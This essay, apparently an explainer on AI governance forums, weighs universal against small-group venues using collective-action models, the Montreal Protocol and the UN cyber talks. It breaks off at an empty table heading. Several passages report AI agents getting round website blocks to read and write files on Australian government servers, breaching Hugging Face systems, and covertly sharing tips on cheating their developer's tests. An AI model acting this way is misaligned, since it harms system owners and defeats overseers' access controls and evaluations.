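# Whether global technology risks need a global forum, and where states can usefully talk about AI

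## What an international forum does, and which ones discuss AI

An international forum is a place where states, and sometimes companies, scientists or campaigners, discuss a subject that concerns more than one country. Governments now discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in more than a dozen forums, from the United Nations (UN) General Assembly to a small dialogue between the United States and China. Governments disagree about which forums matter, and in particular whether a danger that could affect every country needs a forum open to all of them.

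If a foreign company's AI system harms a country's citizens, their government has to decide whom to call first and where to raise the matter afterwards.

Australia faced a mild version of this problem in 2026. At a *Press conference* (2026) in New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an AI agent, a program that pursues a task through many steps on its own, had got into a government website in June. Researchers at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, were using the company's agent to study public spending on medicines. When a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its requests, the agent got round the blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to the server. Investigators had found no sign that it reached anyone's personal data.

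OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, Information Age reported in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails that a minister had tabled in parliament. The company wrote to the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, using an address for public tip-offs. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only after nine days. Albanese then telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain. Both men were in New York for the General Assembly, where Albanese had touched on the risks of AI in a speech that week.

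Each of these contacts did something the others could not. The email provided the technical facts, though late. The call let a head of government protest directly to the person responsible, and the speech raised the general concern with every other state. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised, called such incidents "an emerging global challenge" and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose them. That offer covers only one company and one country, but other governments have the same interest in how these incidents are disclosed.

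### Transnational technologies and global risks

A transnational technology is one whose development, use or harmful effects cross national borders. AI meets all three conditions. For example, an American company may train a model on Taiwanese chips and sell it in Brazil, and the model may then break into a server in Canberra.

A global risk is one that could do serious harm in most parts of the world, wherever it starts. The Medicare breach crossed a border, but the damage stayed in one country, so it was a transnational incident and not a global risk. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 discussed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes their warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cyber security and biotechnology. If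 a model helped someone make a contagious pathogen, the disease would spread beyond the country that trained the model.

The difference affects the choice of forum, because two countries can often settle a problem that involves only them. The fact that a technology crosses borders does not by itself show that every country must take part in the talks.

### Talking, making rules and inspecting

A forum, or venue, can meet regularly or only once, and it need not make rules. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as "a platform to discuss international cooperation". The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, and two co-chairs then write a summary. Its mandate does not allow it to adopt binding rules, license models or enter laboratories.

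A rule-making body can adopt rules that bind its members or the companies under their law, as the European Union (EU) did with its AI Act. An inspecting body checks whether people follow the rules. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites and compare what they find with what the state has declared. No worldwide body inspects AI in this way.

Many disputes about "global governance of AI" confuse different kinds of institution. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and found seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and setting norms, coordinating policy, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits or access. Only the first two consist mainly of discussion. People who confuse a discussion forum with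 an enforcement body judge it by powers it does not have, so a government that fears inspections may stay away, and a campaigner who wants them may call the forum worthless.

The wary government has a point, though, because a forum set up for discussion can later become a place for negotiation. Oweke notes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that when UN members review the Dialogue in 2027 or 2028, they could add a negotiated outcome or begin work on a legal instrument. They could also decide to end the Dialogue.

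### What talk can achieve

Without making a single binding rule, states that talk to each other can still get at least six things out of it:

- Shared facts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess evidence and do not recommend policy, reported in 2026 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.
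- Early warning. A government that learns how an AI agent broke into its server can alert others that run the same software.
- A common vocabulary. The Bletchley Park declaration gave governments shared terms for the risks of frontier AI.
- Crisis contact. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.
- Agreed norms. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, called in June 2026 for AI systems that suit the age of the children who use them.
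- Bargaining over access. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, want assurances that they will keep their access to American frontier models.

The figures on computing power and the last two examples come from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing on that year's meetings that also summarizes experts' views of them.

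Some of a forum's other five functions depend on a shared vocabulary. ChinaTechNews, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), printed the two governments' announcements of their new channel one after the other. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents". The difference in name is harmless, but an alert line is of little use until both governments agree on what counts as an incident. Such agreement takes work even within one country. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have had to coordinate their definitions.

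Norms can also have effects without legal force. Maas and Villalobos point out that when negotiations for a stricter regime stall, states sometimes fall back on informal standards, which others may adopt even though nobody can enforce them.

### Types of venue

Every UN member state may take part in a universal forum on equal terms. A club admits only a few states, which its members choose for their shared outlook, wealth or capability. An issue-specific forum has a mandate for one use or one danger of a technology, such as autonomous weapons. A regional forum draws its core members from one part of the world. Bilateral talks involve two governments. Diplomats use the term "track two" for unofficial talks among scientists, former officials or other experts who do not speak for their governments.

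These types are based on two criteria, who may join and what is on the agenda, so one venue can belong to two types. The word "multilateral" does not distinguish them. Natorski takes the classic definition from the political scientist John Ruggie, under which the word covers any coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. Both the G7 and the whole UN fit this definition, so calling for a multilateral answer to AI does not specify how many states should take part.

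These were the main venues for discussing AI in December 2026. Tanner and colleagues are the source for most of that year's hosts and head counts.

| Venue | Who takes part | Host or convenor | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society | UN; Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | Universal |
| Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | UN | Expert body that reports to the Global Dialogue |
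| General Assembly, on military AI | All 193 UN member states | UN, New York | Universal |
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | UN, New York | Restricted UN body |
| AI for Good Global Summit | Governments, UN agencies, companies, researchers | International Telecommunication Union, Geneva | Universal |
| AI summit series | States, companies and others at the host's invitation | Changes each time; Switzerland in 2027 | By invitation |
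| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Rotates; France in 2026 | Club |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Mostly high-income states | Secretariat in Paris | Club |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories (June 2026) | US State Department | Club |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories (July 2026) | China; provisional seat in Shanghai | Between club and universal |
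| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | The two governments | Bilateral |
| Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Parties to the convention | UN, Geneva | Issue-specific |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits | States, companies and researchers | Changes each time | Issue-specific |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | 21 economies | Rotates; China in 2026 | Regional |
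| EU, Association of Southeast Asian Nations, African Union | Member states of each region | Brussels, Jakarta, Addis Ababa | Regional |
| US–China expert dialogues | Scientists, former officials | Think tanks and universities | Track two |

Two entries fit the scheme badly. The host of each AI summit decides whom to invite, so the series has no fixed membership. Most states have not signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization, although China presents it as the opposite of an exclusive club.

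The venues also differ in subject matter. The UN General Assembly limited both the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to the non-military domain, so a government worried about AI in weapons has to raise it elsewhere. The General Assembly took up military AI only in 2024. Before that, states had discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

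### Five questions to ask of any venue

Venues as unlike as a hotline and a plenary of 193 states need some common measure. Five questions supply one.

A forum's membership list shows only partly who takes part, since a state can send its president or a junior official. The United States took part in the first Global Dialogue at working level, with a speech by a White House adviser. Attendance also matters for a forum's legitimacy, meaning its standing among those its decisions affect. A country may reject a sensible text because nobody consulted it.

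Officials can be more candid when their remarks won't be attributed to them. On a public webcast, they defend their country's position. Some meetings instead use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

Much of the expertise a forum needs to discuss AI sits inside a few companies. In *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), ABC News reported a minister's admission that the government was not confident it knew what the AI agent had done until OpenAI's staff briefed officials, twelve days after the company's email. A forum made up only of diplomats could not have given officials that information.

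A forum may produce a treaty, a declaration, a scientific report, a chair's summary or just a contact telephone number. The result depends largely on procedure. Under a consensus rule, participants adopt a text only if no state formally objects, so a single government can block or dilute it. Two co-chairs can avoid that obstacle by writing a summary in their own name, but the summary then commits nobody else.

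Another question is whether states or companies change what they do after the meeting. This is the hardest of the five questions to answer, because governments change policy for many reasons at once and seldom credit a conference.

"Productive" means different things for different purposes, so the answers do not add up to a single score. Crisis contact needs secrecy and few people. If a developer lost control of a model, officials would have to admit embarrassing facts within hours, which they are unlikely to do in front of an audience. They would also do better if they already knew each other, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. In mid-November, EconoTimes described the channel between them as still under development in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence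 Incidents*.

A norm, by contrast, benefits from publicity and many participants, even if they make debate slow and rather stiff. Outsiders can hold a state to a standard only if they know it exists, and a standard that six states accept leaves the others free to ignore it. Shared facts should come from a body that keeps its distance from the governments that will use them. The co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, for example, declined to recommend policy because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. Bargaining over access has to include the states and companies that control the chips and models, along with those that want them.

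People at the same meeting may not agree on what it is for. Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to build and use AI. Tanner and colleagues note that no other group did so. Most of the others put safety first. A Dialogue that raised money for computing centres but achieved nothing on dangerous models would therefore have met the governments' top priority while failing on that of most other groups.

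## The argument that a global risk needs a global forum

People who want every state to take part in talks on AI usually reason from the reach of the danger to the size of the room. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), for example, works from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

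1. The harms of the technology cross borders.
2. No single state and no small group of states can manage those harms alone.
3. Everyone exposed to a risk has a claim to be heard about it.
4. States can manage a risk jointly, and give the exposed a fair hearing, only if they discuss it together.
5. So a global risk requires a forum open to every state.

The word "requires" is ambiguous. A universal forum might be necessary for effectiveness, because states cannot control the danger without one. Or it might be necessary for legitimacy, because without one the people affected by a decision would have good reason to reject it, even if it worked.

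If five governments secretly agreed on effective safeguards for every advanced AI laboratory in the world, the other 188 UN members would still be living under rules they had never seen. A debate among all 193 members would include every state, but it would be ineffective if AI companies ignored it.

### Coeckelbergh's moral argument

*The case for global governance of AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2024) makes the moral version of the argument. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who now sits on the Scientific Panel, argues that as AI grows more powerful, people have a responsibility to see that it benefits humanity as a whole and to deal with its risks. The risks he lists range from bias and job losses to military use. In his view, national rules cannot fully meet this responsibility because AI's effects cross borders. He concludes that only global cooperation and global governance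 can.

Others have tried to strengthen the case by drawing on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that life without a state would be miserable and short. On this view, countries with no authority above them will race to lower their standards. Coeckelbergh thinks the argument doesn't need Hobbes. The EU, the United States and China had all begun to regulate AI when he wrote, so things may not be so bleak. But European laws don't protect people who live elsewhere, which he thinks is unjust whether or not there is a race. He also doubts predictions that machines will match human intelligence, and thinks the ordinary risks are reason enough without them.

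He then answers four objections.

Some critics say that global governance would be undemocratic. Coeckelbergh replies that they are picturing a world government, but that councils and international agreements are also forms of governance and can be more democratic than the UN is now. He admits that nobody has worked out how to achieve that. A forum that only discusses is less vulnerable to this criticism, since it takes no decisions away from national parliaments. But it gives a country of ten thousand people the same seat as India, so it does not represent people equally.

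He points out that states have already accepted global rules for aviation and nuclear technology, in reply to those who call the project unrealistic because states guard their sovereignty. The nuclear record is more mixed than that suggests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to give an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of these works, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

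A third group of critics doubts that countries with different values could agree on an ethics of AI. In reply, Coeckelbergh points to human rights law and to the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. This is a fair answer for general principles, but two governments can both endorse "transparency" and still disagree about who may inspect a company's model.

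The last worry is that global rules would slow innovation. Coeckelbergh replies that the technology industry itself asks for regulation, presumably because companies like stable rules. This is his weakest reply. Earlier in the paper he complains that people like OpenAI's Sam Altman create the problem and then claim to sell the solution. If he is right, their requests for regulation are poor evidence that regulation would do no harm.

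Even if all four replies succeed, they show only that global governance is permissible and possible. Coeckelbergh's claim that it is necessary depends on where AI's harms fall and who can prevent them.

### The harms that crossed borders in 2026

OpenAI's agents got into or misused other people's systems in at least three episodes that came to light in 2026. The Medicare breach was part of a wider one that affected websites or systems at four public bodies, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026): the agency that runs Medicare, the national health statistics institute, Victoria's health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. In July OpenAI disclosed that other agents had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki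 website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months to a little-used German-language programming wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests OpenAI was giving them.

The Australian and German cases crossed borders. The Hugging Face breach may not have, because the company has its headquarters in New York. None of the three was a global risk, but they show that a country cannot choose whether to be exposed. Australia had not licensed or bought the agent, and was exposed only because it had public websites.

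OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. No American law required OpenAI to disclose anything. OpenAI emailed Australia late and then apologised. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company admitted it had mishandled the incident when its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The breach has since strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, Information Age reports.

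So a bloc of 27 states with a large market had legal power over the company without a global forum. It is unclear whether the law made OpenAI report any faster, since the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The law also stops at the EU's borders, which is Coeckelbergh's complaint about islands of regulation. A small country with no such law, and with a market too small to matter to OpenAI, has to rely on the company's goodwill. Nolan reports that OpenAI itself argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

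### Which risks a few states could manage

Whether a small group of states can handle a cross-border danger depends on whose efforts determine the outcome. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems into five types on this basis. The last column of this table extends his scheme to AI, which he was not writing about.

| Type | What decides the outcome | Example outside AI | Closest AI problem |
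|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best attempt by any one state or group | Deflecting an asteroid | Finding a reliable way to control advanced systems |
| Weakest link | The poorest effort anywhere | Eradicating smallpox | Misuse by criminals or terrorists |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of everyone's efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Unequal access to AI |
| Mutual restraint | Whether states refrain from something | Not testing nuclear weapons | Building systems nobody can control; risky open-weight releases |
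| Coordination | Whether states do the same thing | Measuring time | Technical standards |

Misuse is a weakest-link problem because a criminal blocked by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. The least guarded capable model therefore determines how well everyone is protected. The number of states that have to act depends on how many have companies that make capable models.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct a system they have built, appears twice in the table. If one laboratory found a reliable method of control and published it, every other laboratory could use it. The Scientific Panel reports that such methods are lacking. Until someone finds them, safety depends on restraint by the companies and governments that can build such systems.

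Open-weight releases also call for restraint. The developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it. Nobody can recall it afterwards. If a model is too dangerous for anyone to release, every developer that has one must hold back, because a single release defeats the restraint of all the others.

Technical standards are easier to set. A few large states can agree on how to test a model or what to call an incident, and others will often adopt the standard simply because their partners use it. Money, chips and training from any provider help reduce unequal access, but the countries that lack them know best what they need.

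The case for a small group is that few countries build the most capable models. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The Scientific Panel reports that in 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models, China 35, and the rest of the world 13. For some steps in making AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, as ASML in the Netherlands does for one kind of chip-making machine. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on what their companies may train would cover most of the world's capacity to build dangerous models.

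The small groups that already exist leave out important governments. The G7 does not include China, and talks between the United States and China do not include the Netherlands. Even a forum open to every UN member state would leave out one of the governments that matter most, because Taiwan, home of the leading chip manufacturer TSMC, has no seat at the UN.

The main argument against a small group is the spread of open-weight models. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but running or adapting an existing one takes far less. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports a Scientific Panel brief's finding that countries can adapt open models at modest cost with rented computing power and local data. This helps poorer countries, but the same openness lets a user remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can neither see the misuse nor stop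 it. A country's share of the world's supercomputers is therefore a poor guide to whether someone there can do harm with AI.

This removes only part of the small group's advantage. A few developers, most of them in two countries, still decide whether to release a model, and their governments can influence that decision. A small group could therefore manage the training and release of models. It could not manage the consequences of a release by itself, because protection then depends on police forces, hospitals and software maintainers in every country that has something to attack.

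### How the size of a group affects the incentive to act

A simple model illustrates another, more general reason to expect trouble in large groups. Suppose N states face a common danger, which they avert if at least M of them act. Each state has to decide without knowing what the others will do, and expects each of them to act with probability p.

One state's action makes a difference only if exactly M−1 of the others act. With fewer, the effort fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. The probability that the state is decisive is therefore

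C(N−1, M−1) · p^(M−1) · (1−p)^(N−M)

where C(N−1, M−1) is the number of ways to choose M−1 states from the N−1 others.

Suppose three of five states must act to avert a loss, and the probability p that each of the other states acts is 0.6. Our state is decisive if exactly two of the other four act. There are six such pairs, each with probability 0.6² × 0.4² = 0.0576, so the probability that our state is decisive is about 0.35. If averting the loss is worth 100 to the state, it can expect to gain about 35 by acting. This is more than the 20 it gives up by acting, so acting is worthwhile.

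The next table changes only the size of the group. The values are the same, and 60% of the states must still act.

| States (N) | Must act (M) | Chance of being decisive | Expected gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.35 | +15 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.21 | +1 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.18 | −2 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.11 | −9 |

When the number of states reaches somewhere between 15 and 20, acting stops being worthwhile for each of them. Every state would still be better off if enough of them acted, but as the group grows, each has less reason to think that its own contribution will determine whether enough do.

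Cooperation is harder in weakest-link problems, where every state must act. In the small group of five, a state's action would be decisive only if the other four also acted. The chance of that would be 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, which is too low to make acting worthwhile. A small group solves this kind of problem only if its members can be fairly sure that the others will act.

The model leaves out communication, leadership and side payments, each of which can reverse the result. In a real forum, states can ask what others will do instead of guessing. If 29 of the other 49 states had made promises to act that everyone believed, and the remaining 20 had refused, the thirtieth state would know that its action was decisive and would gain by acting. A powerful state can also go first and do more than its share, and rich states can pay poor ones to take part. The example shows why it is hard for many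 states to act without an understanding among them, which is no reason for them to avoid talking and could even be an argument for it.

In two more elaborate models, both built with climate change in mind, cooperation also did better on a smaller scale. In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (2011), Santos and Pacheco simulated players who could give up part of their wealth for a common goal. If too few in a group contributed, everyone in it risked losing what they had left. Players tended to copy those who were doing better. Cooperation had the best chance in small groups, when the risk was high and the goal required contributions from many members. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (2013), by Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, added institutions that punish players who don't contribute. Many local institutions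 did more for cooperation than a single global one, mainly when players thought the risk was low.

The players in these models imitate one another and cannot negotiate, which seriously limits what the models can show about negotiation. Each group also succeeds or fails on its own. That is reasonably accurate for emissions, since a ton of carbon saved in one region helps even if another region saves none, but it is a poor fit for a dangerous open-weight AI model, which one group of developers can make public even if nine others hold back.

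### Who has a claim to be heard

In political theory, the all-affected principle is the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The premise about a hearing is a mild form of this principle, since a claim to be heard is weaker than a claim to a vote and much weaker than a claim to a veto.

By this standard, the main talks on AI looked inadequate in 2024. An advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General reviewed seven leading international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries were parties to all seven, while 118 countries were parties to none.

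*The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, responded sharply to the figures in a leaked draft of the body's report. Cameron Kerry argued that the figures were no sign of anything improper, because AI had advanced the most in the G7 countries, which therefore had the most pressing need to act and the resources to do it. In his view, small groups of like-minded states had moved faster and produced more concrete results than 193 states with very different interests could have. He also objected that the draft called the need for global governance "irrefutable" without establishing it. He thought AI needed international cooperation, but not necessarily governance from one centre.

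Kerry's defence is about effectiveness and the count is about legitimacy, so both sides can be right, since a group may be well placed to move first and still owe the others a hearing. The concrete results he cited have also held up less well than he expected. The Canadian bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same month. The EU's AI Act, another of his examples, has lasted, and OpenAI's report on the German wiki went to the European Commission, which helps enforce the Act.

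Kerry had a better point about the figures. The body counted parties to seven documents, but a country could be heard without being a party. All UN members took part in adopting UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the G7 invites guests such as leaders from the African Union. Kerry names 19 countries of the Global South, from Argentina to the United Arab Emirates, that belonged to at least one of the groups then working on AI. Still, even if all 19 were among the 118, 99 would remain. Guests also depend on an invitation from the host, and the next host may not invite them. In July 2026 the Scientific Panel repeated the figure of 118 as a count of countries "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That description was out of date within a week, when the Global Dialogue opened to every member state.

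Giving more countries a hearing can also make safeguards work better. The Panel found that AI models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit the way people use AI locally. It gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money services in local languages. Officials from seven rich countries are unlikely to anticipate such a scam on their own.

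The premise about common discussion supports a place where any state can raise a matter and learn what smaller groups have agreed, but it doesn't show that every state has to take part in every conversation. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister told the UN General Assembly about the Medicare breach. Such a speech puts a complaint on record in front of every state, which a written submission or a regional spokesman does less well. But a universal meeting has little time for anything else. If each of 193 states spoke for five minutes, the speeches would last 16 hours, about as long as an entire two-day Global Dialogue. Detailed work has to happen in smaller groups in any case.

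### Two earlier technologies: recombinant DNA and ozone-depleting chemicals

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg called for a pause on some of the experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists and some from abroad, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach for the work it funded. Britain set up an advisory group the same year.

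Altered bacteria could have crossed borders as easily as any others, so they were a possible global risk. Scientists and a few governments dealt with it without a universal forum, and no epidemic followed. This is only weak evidence against the claim that every such risk needs one, because the danger turned out to be smaller than the biologists had feared and a much worse system might have done as well. The organisers of Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union, whose scientists attended, was by then building a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty open to all states, did not stop that programme either. It came into force a month after Asilomar with the Soviet Union as a party, but it had no inspectors.

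Asilomar would be harder to repeat for AI. Most of the scientists involved depended on public grants, and the funder could attach conditions to the money. But private companies made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Scientific Panel.

Ozone-depleting chemicals make a better test, because the danger was real and worldwide. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the layer of the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light, wherever they are released. In September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut their use. It needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, provided those parties accounted for two thirds of world consumption. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

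The negotiators gave other states reasons to join. Parties to the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to make their cuts, and in 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to help them pay. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The first members needed both, because growing production in two such large countries might have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere. Aggregate-effort problems tend to follow this pattern, in which a few big contributors can start the work but need others to finish it.

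The UN Environment Programme ran the Montreal negotiations, and any state could attend, so the protocol's success is not evidence for closed clubs. Few states signed at first, but the latecomers negotiated better terms before they joined. The chemicals were also much easier to control than AI is. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and customs officers can inspect a drum of refrigerant but can't stop the spread of model weights that anyone may download.

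### The version that survives

The argument fails if it means that states cannot begin to manage a global risk until all of them take part. Restraint in training frontier models depends on a few governments and companies, and an agreement among them would be worth having even if they consulted nobody else.

A more modest version of the argument holds. When a few states set terms that others will have to live with, legitimacy requires a forum where any state can be heard, and states should be heard early enough to change the terms. Effectiveness requires such a forum only for some problems, mainly those where the weakest link could be in any country or where the remedy depends on what everyone contributes. These include warning countries about an open-weight model already in circulation and helping countries that lack AI. On other problems, a small group of states may act first, as long as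 others can join later on terms they helped shape.

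## Cyber security at the UN, in a small group and then with every state

The UN's talks on cyber security are a rare chance to compare a small forum with a universal one. Diplomats discussed what states may do to each other through computer networks, first in small closed groups and then in a group open to every UN member state.

Russia brought cyber security to the General Assembly in 1998. Six expert groups followed from 2004, then two groups open to every state from 2019, and a permanent forum began work in 2026. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) describe these bodies in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a volume from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

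### The expert groups and the eleven norms

Governments nominated the 15 to 25 members of a Group of Governmental Experts, and the five permanent members of the Security Council always had a seat. According to ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation that follows the talks, the experts usually met in private for a couple of years and needed consensus to issue a report.

The first group failed to agree on one. The second, in 2010, recommended that states discuss norms for their conduct. In 2013 a group of 15, with American, Russian and Chinese members, agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, which Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) describes as a breakthrough. Two years later a group of 20 wrote eleven voluntary norms. In short, they ask states to:

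1. cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and secure;
2. consider all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident;
3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts;
4. exchange information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy;
6. not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids;
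7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. help other states whose infrastructure is under attack, if asked;
9. keep the supply chain for hardware and software secure;
10. report software flaws responsibly;
11. not attack other countries' computer emergency teams, or use their own to attack others.

None of the eleven forbids ordinary spying.

The fifth group, with 25 members, broke up in June 2017 without a report. Its members could not agree on how international law applies, especially on whether a state may respond to a cyber attack with countermeasures or in self-defence. The American expert wanted the report to affirm that it may. The Cuban expert objected that this would help legitimise war in cyberspace.

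### Two groups at the same time

In 2018 Russia proposed an Open-Ended Working Group, meaning one that any UN member state could join. Russia said it wanted to make the talks more democratic and transparent, and the new group would also give it a larger audience for the binding treaty it wanted. The United States objected that the Russian resolution reworded norms the experts had already agreed and mixed in others they had not. It wanted another expert group instead.

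In December 2018 the General Assembly created both a group open to every state and a sixth small expert group. It approved the open group by 119 votes to 46 and the expert group by 138 to 12, so at least 64 states must have voted for both. Many governments evidently did not see the two groups as alternatives.

Both groups reported in 2021. The open group reaffirmed the eleven norms, so every member state had now taken part in endorsing them. It also asked states to review how they were carrying out the norms, and stressed the need to protect hospitals, which the pandemic had made urgent. The expert group added guidance on what governments should do to follow each norm. The two reports complemented each other, but small states had struggled to staff both sets of meetings, and many asked for a single forum.

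A second open group, which the Assembly also set up by a divided vote, met from 2021 to July 2025. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired it.

### What the open group added

Delegations spoke more than 800 times about norms in the second open group but did not agree on any new ones. South Africa proposed a norm against AI-powered cyber operations. El Salvador wanted protection for people who break into systems in good faith to find flaws, and Russia wanted a norm against hostile information campaigns. Most states that spoke on the question thought the existing norms were enough and that governments should start by following them. Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others wanted new norms or a treaty. Even a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the existing norms met opposition, and the group's final report only took note of it.

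On norms, the open group mainly gave more states ownership of what the small group had written. Some states wanted that ownership. In 2015 the General Assembly had called on all members to follow the norms, but Iran and Cuba still complained that too few countries had helped to write them. Dominioni and Persi Paoli's volume records no state that openly opposed the norms.

Group size alone does not explain which groups succeeded. In the simple model, joint action is harder for larger groups, but a group of 15 failed in 2005 and a group of 25 succeeded in 2021. The experts had also settled the easier principles before 2015, when relations between the great powers were better. The second open group had to negotiate the harder questions that remained during the war in Ukraine.

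The open group did more with practical tools. Its best-known product is a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. The idea came from the expert groups, which mentioned national contacts in 2013 and proposed a directory in 2015, but 20 states could not name contacts for the other 173. The open group agreed to set up the directory in 2022, and it opened in May 2024 with 92 countries. By October 2025 more than 120 had joined, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*.

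UN officials have tested the directory by emailing each contact to ask for a reply within 24 hours, and by simulating an incident. Its value in a real emergency is less clear. At a July 2026 meeting, according to a machine-made transcript in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Argentina's delegate warned that such tests would not be enough unless states trusted the directory when they needed it. Vanuatu's delegate said the same few officials had to run all of their country's contact channels at once. Tonga's delegate strongly supported the directory, but said that after a 2025 attack on the country's health system, help had come quickly because of its existing relationships with partners.

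Capacity-building, here mostly training and help with laws and emergency teams, also suits a universal forum, because the countries that need it most rarely sat in the expert groups. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, found that African states spoke more often as the talks went on, with the number of African speakers doubling between some sessions. Women gave 37% of the speeches at the first session and about half or more at most later ones, an increase the chapter credits partly to a fellowship for women delegates. UNIDIR helped train the delegates, so it is not neutral, but its counts of speakers are easy to check. The counts show that more countries could take part in the negotiations, but they don't measure whether those countries' networks became safer.

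### The two formats compared

The next table applies the five questions to both formats.

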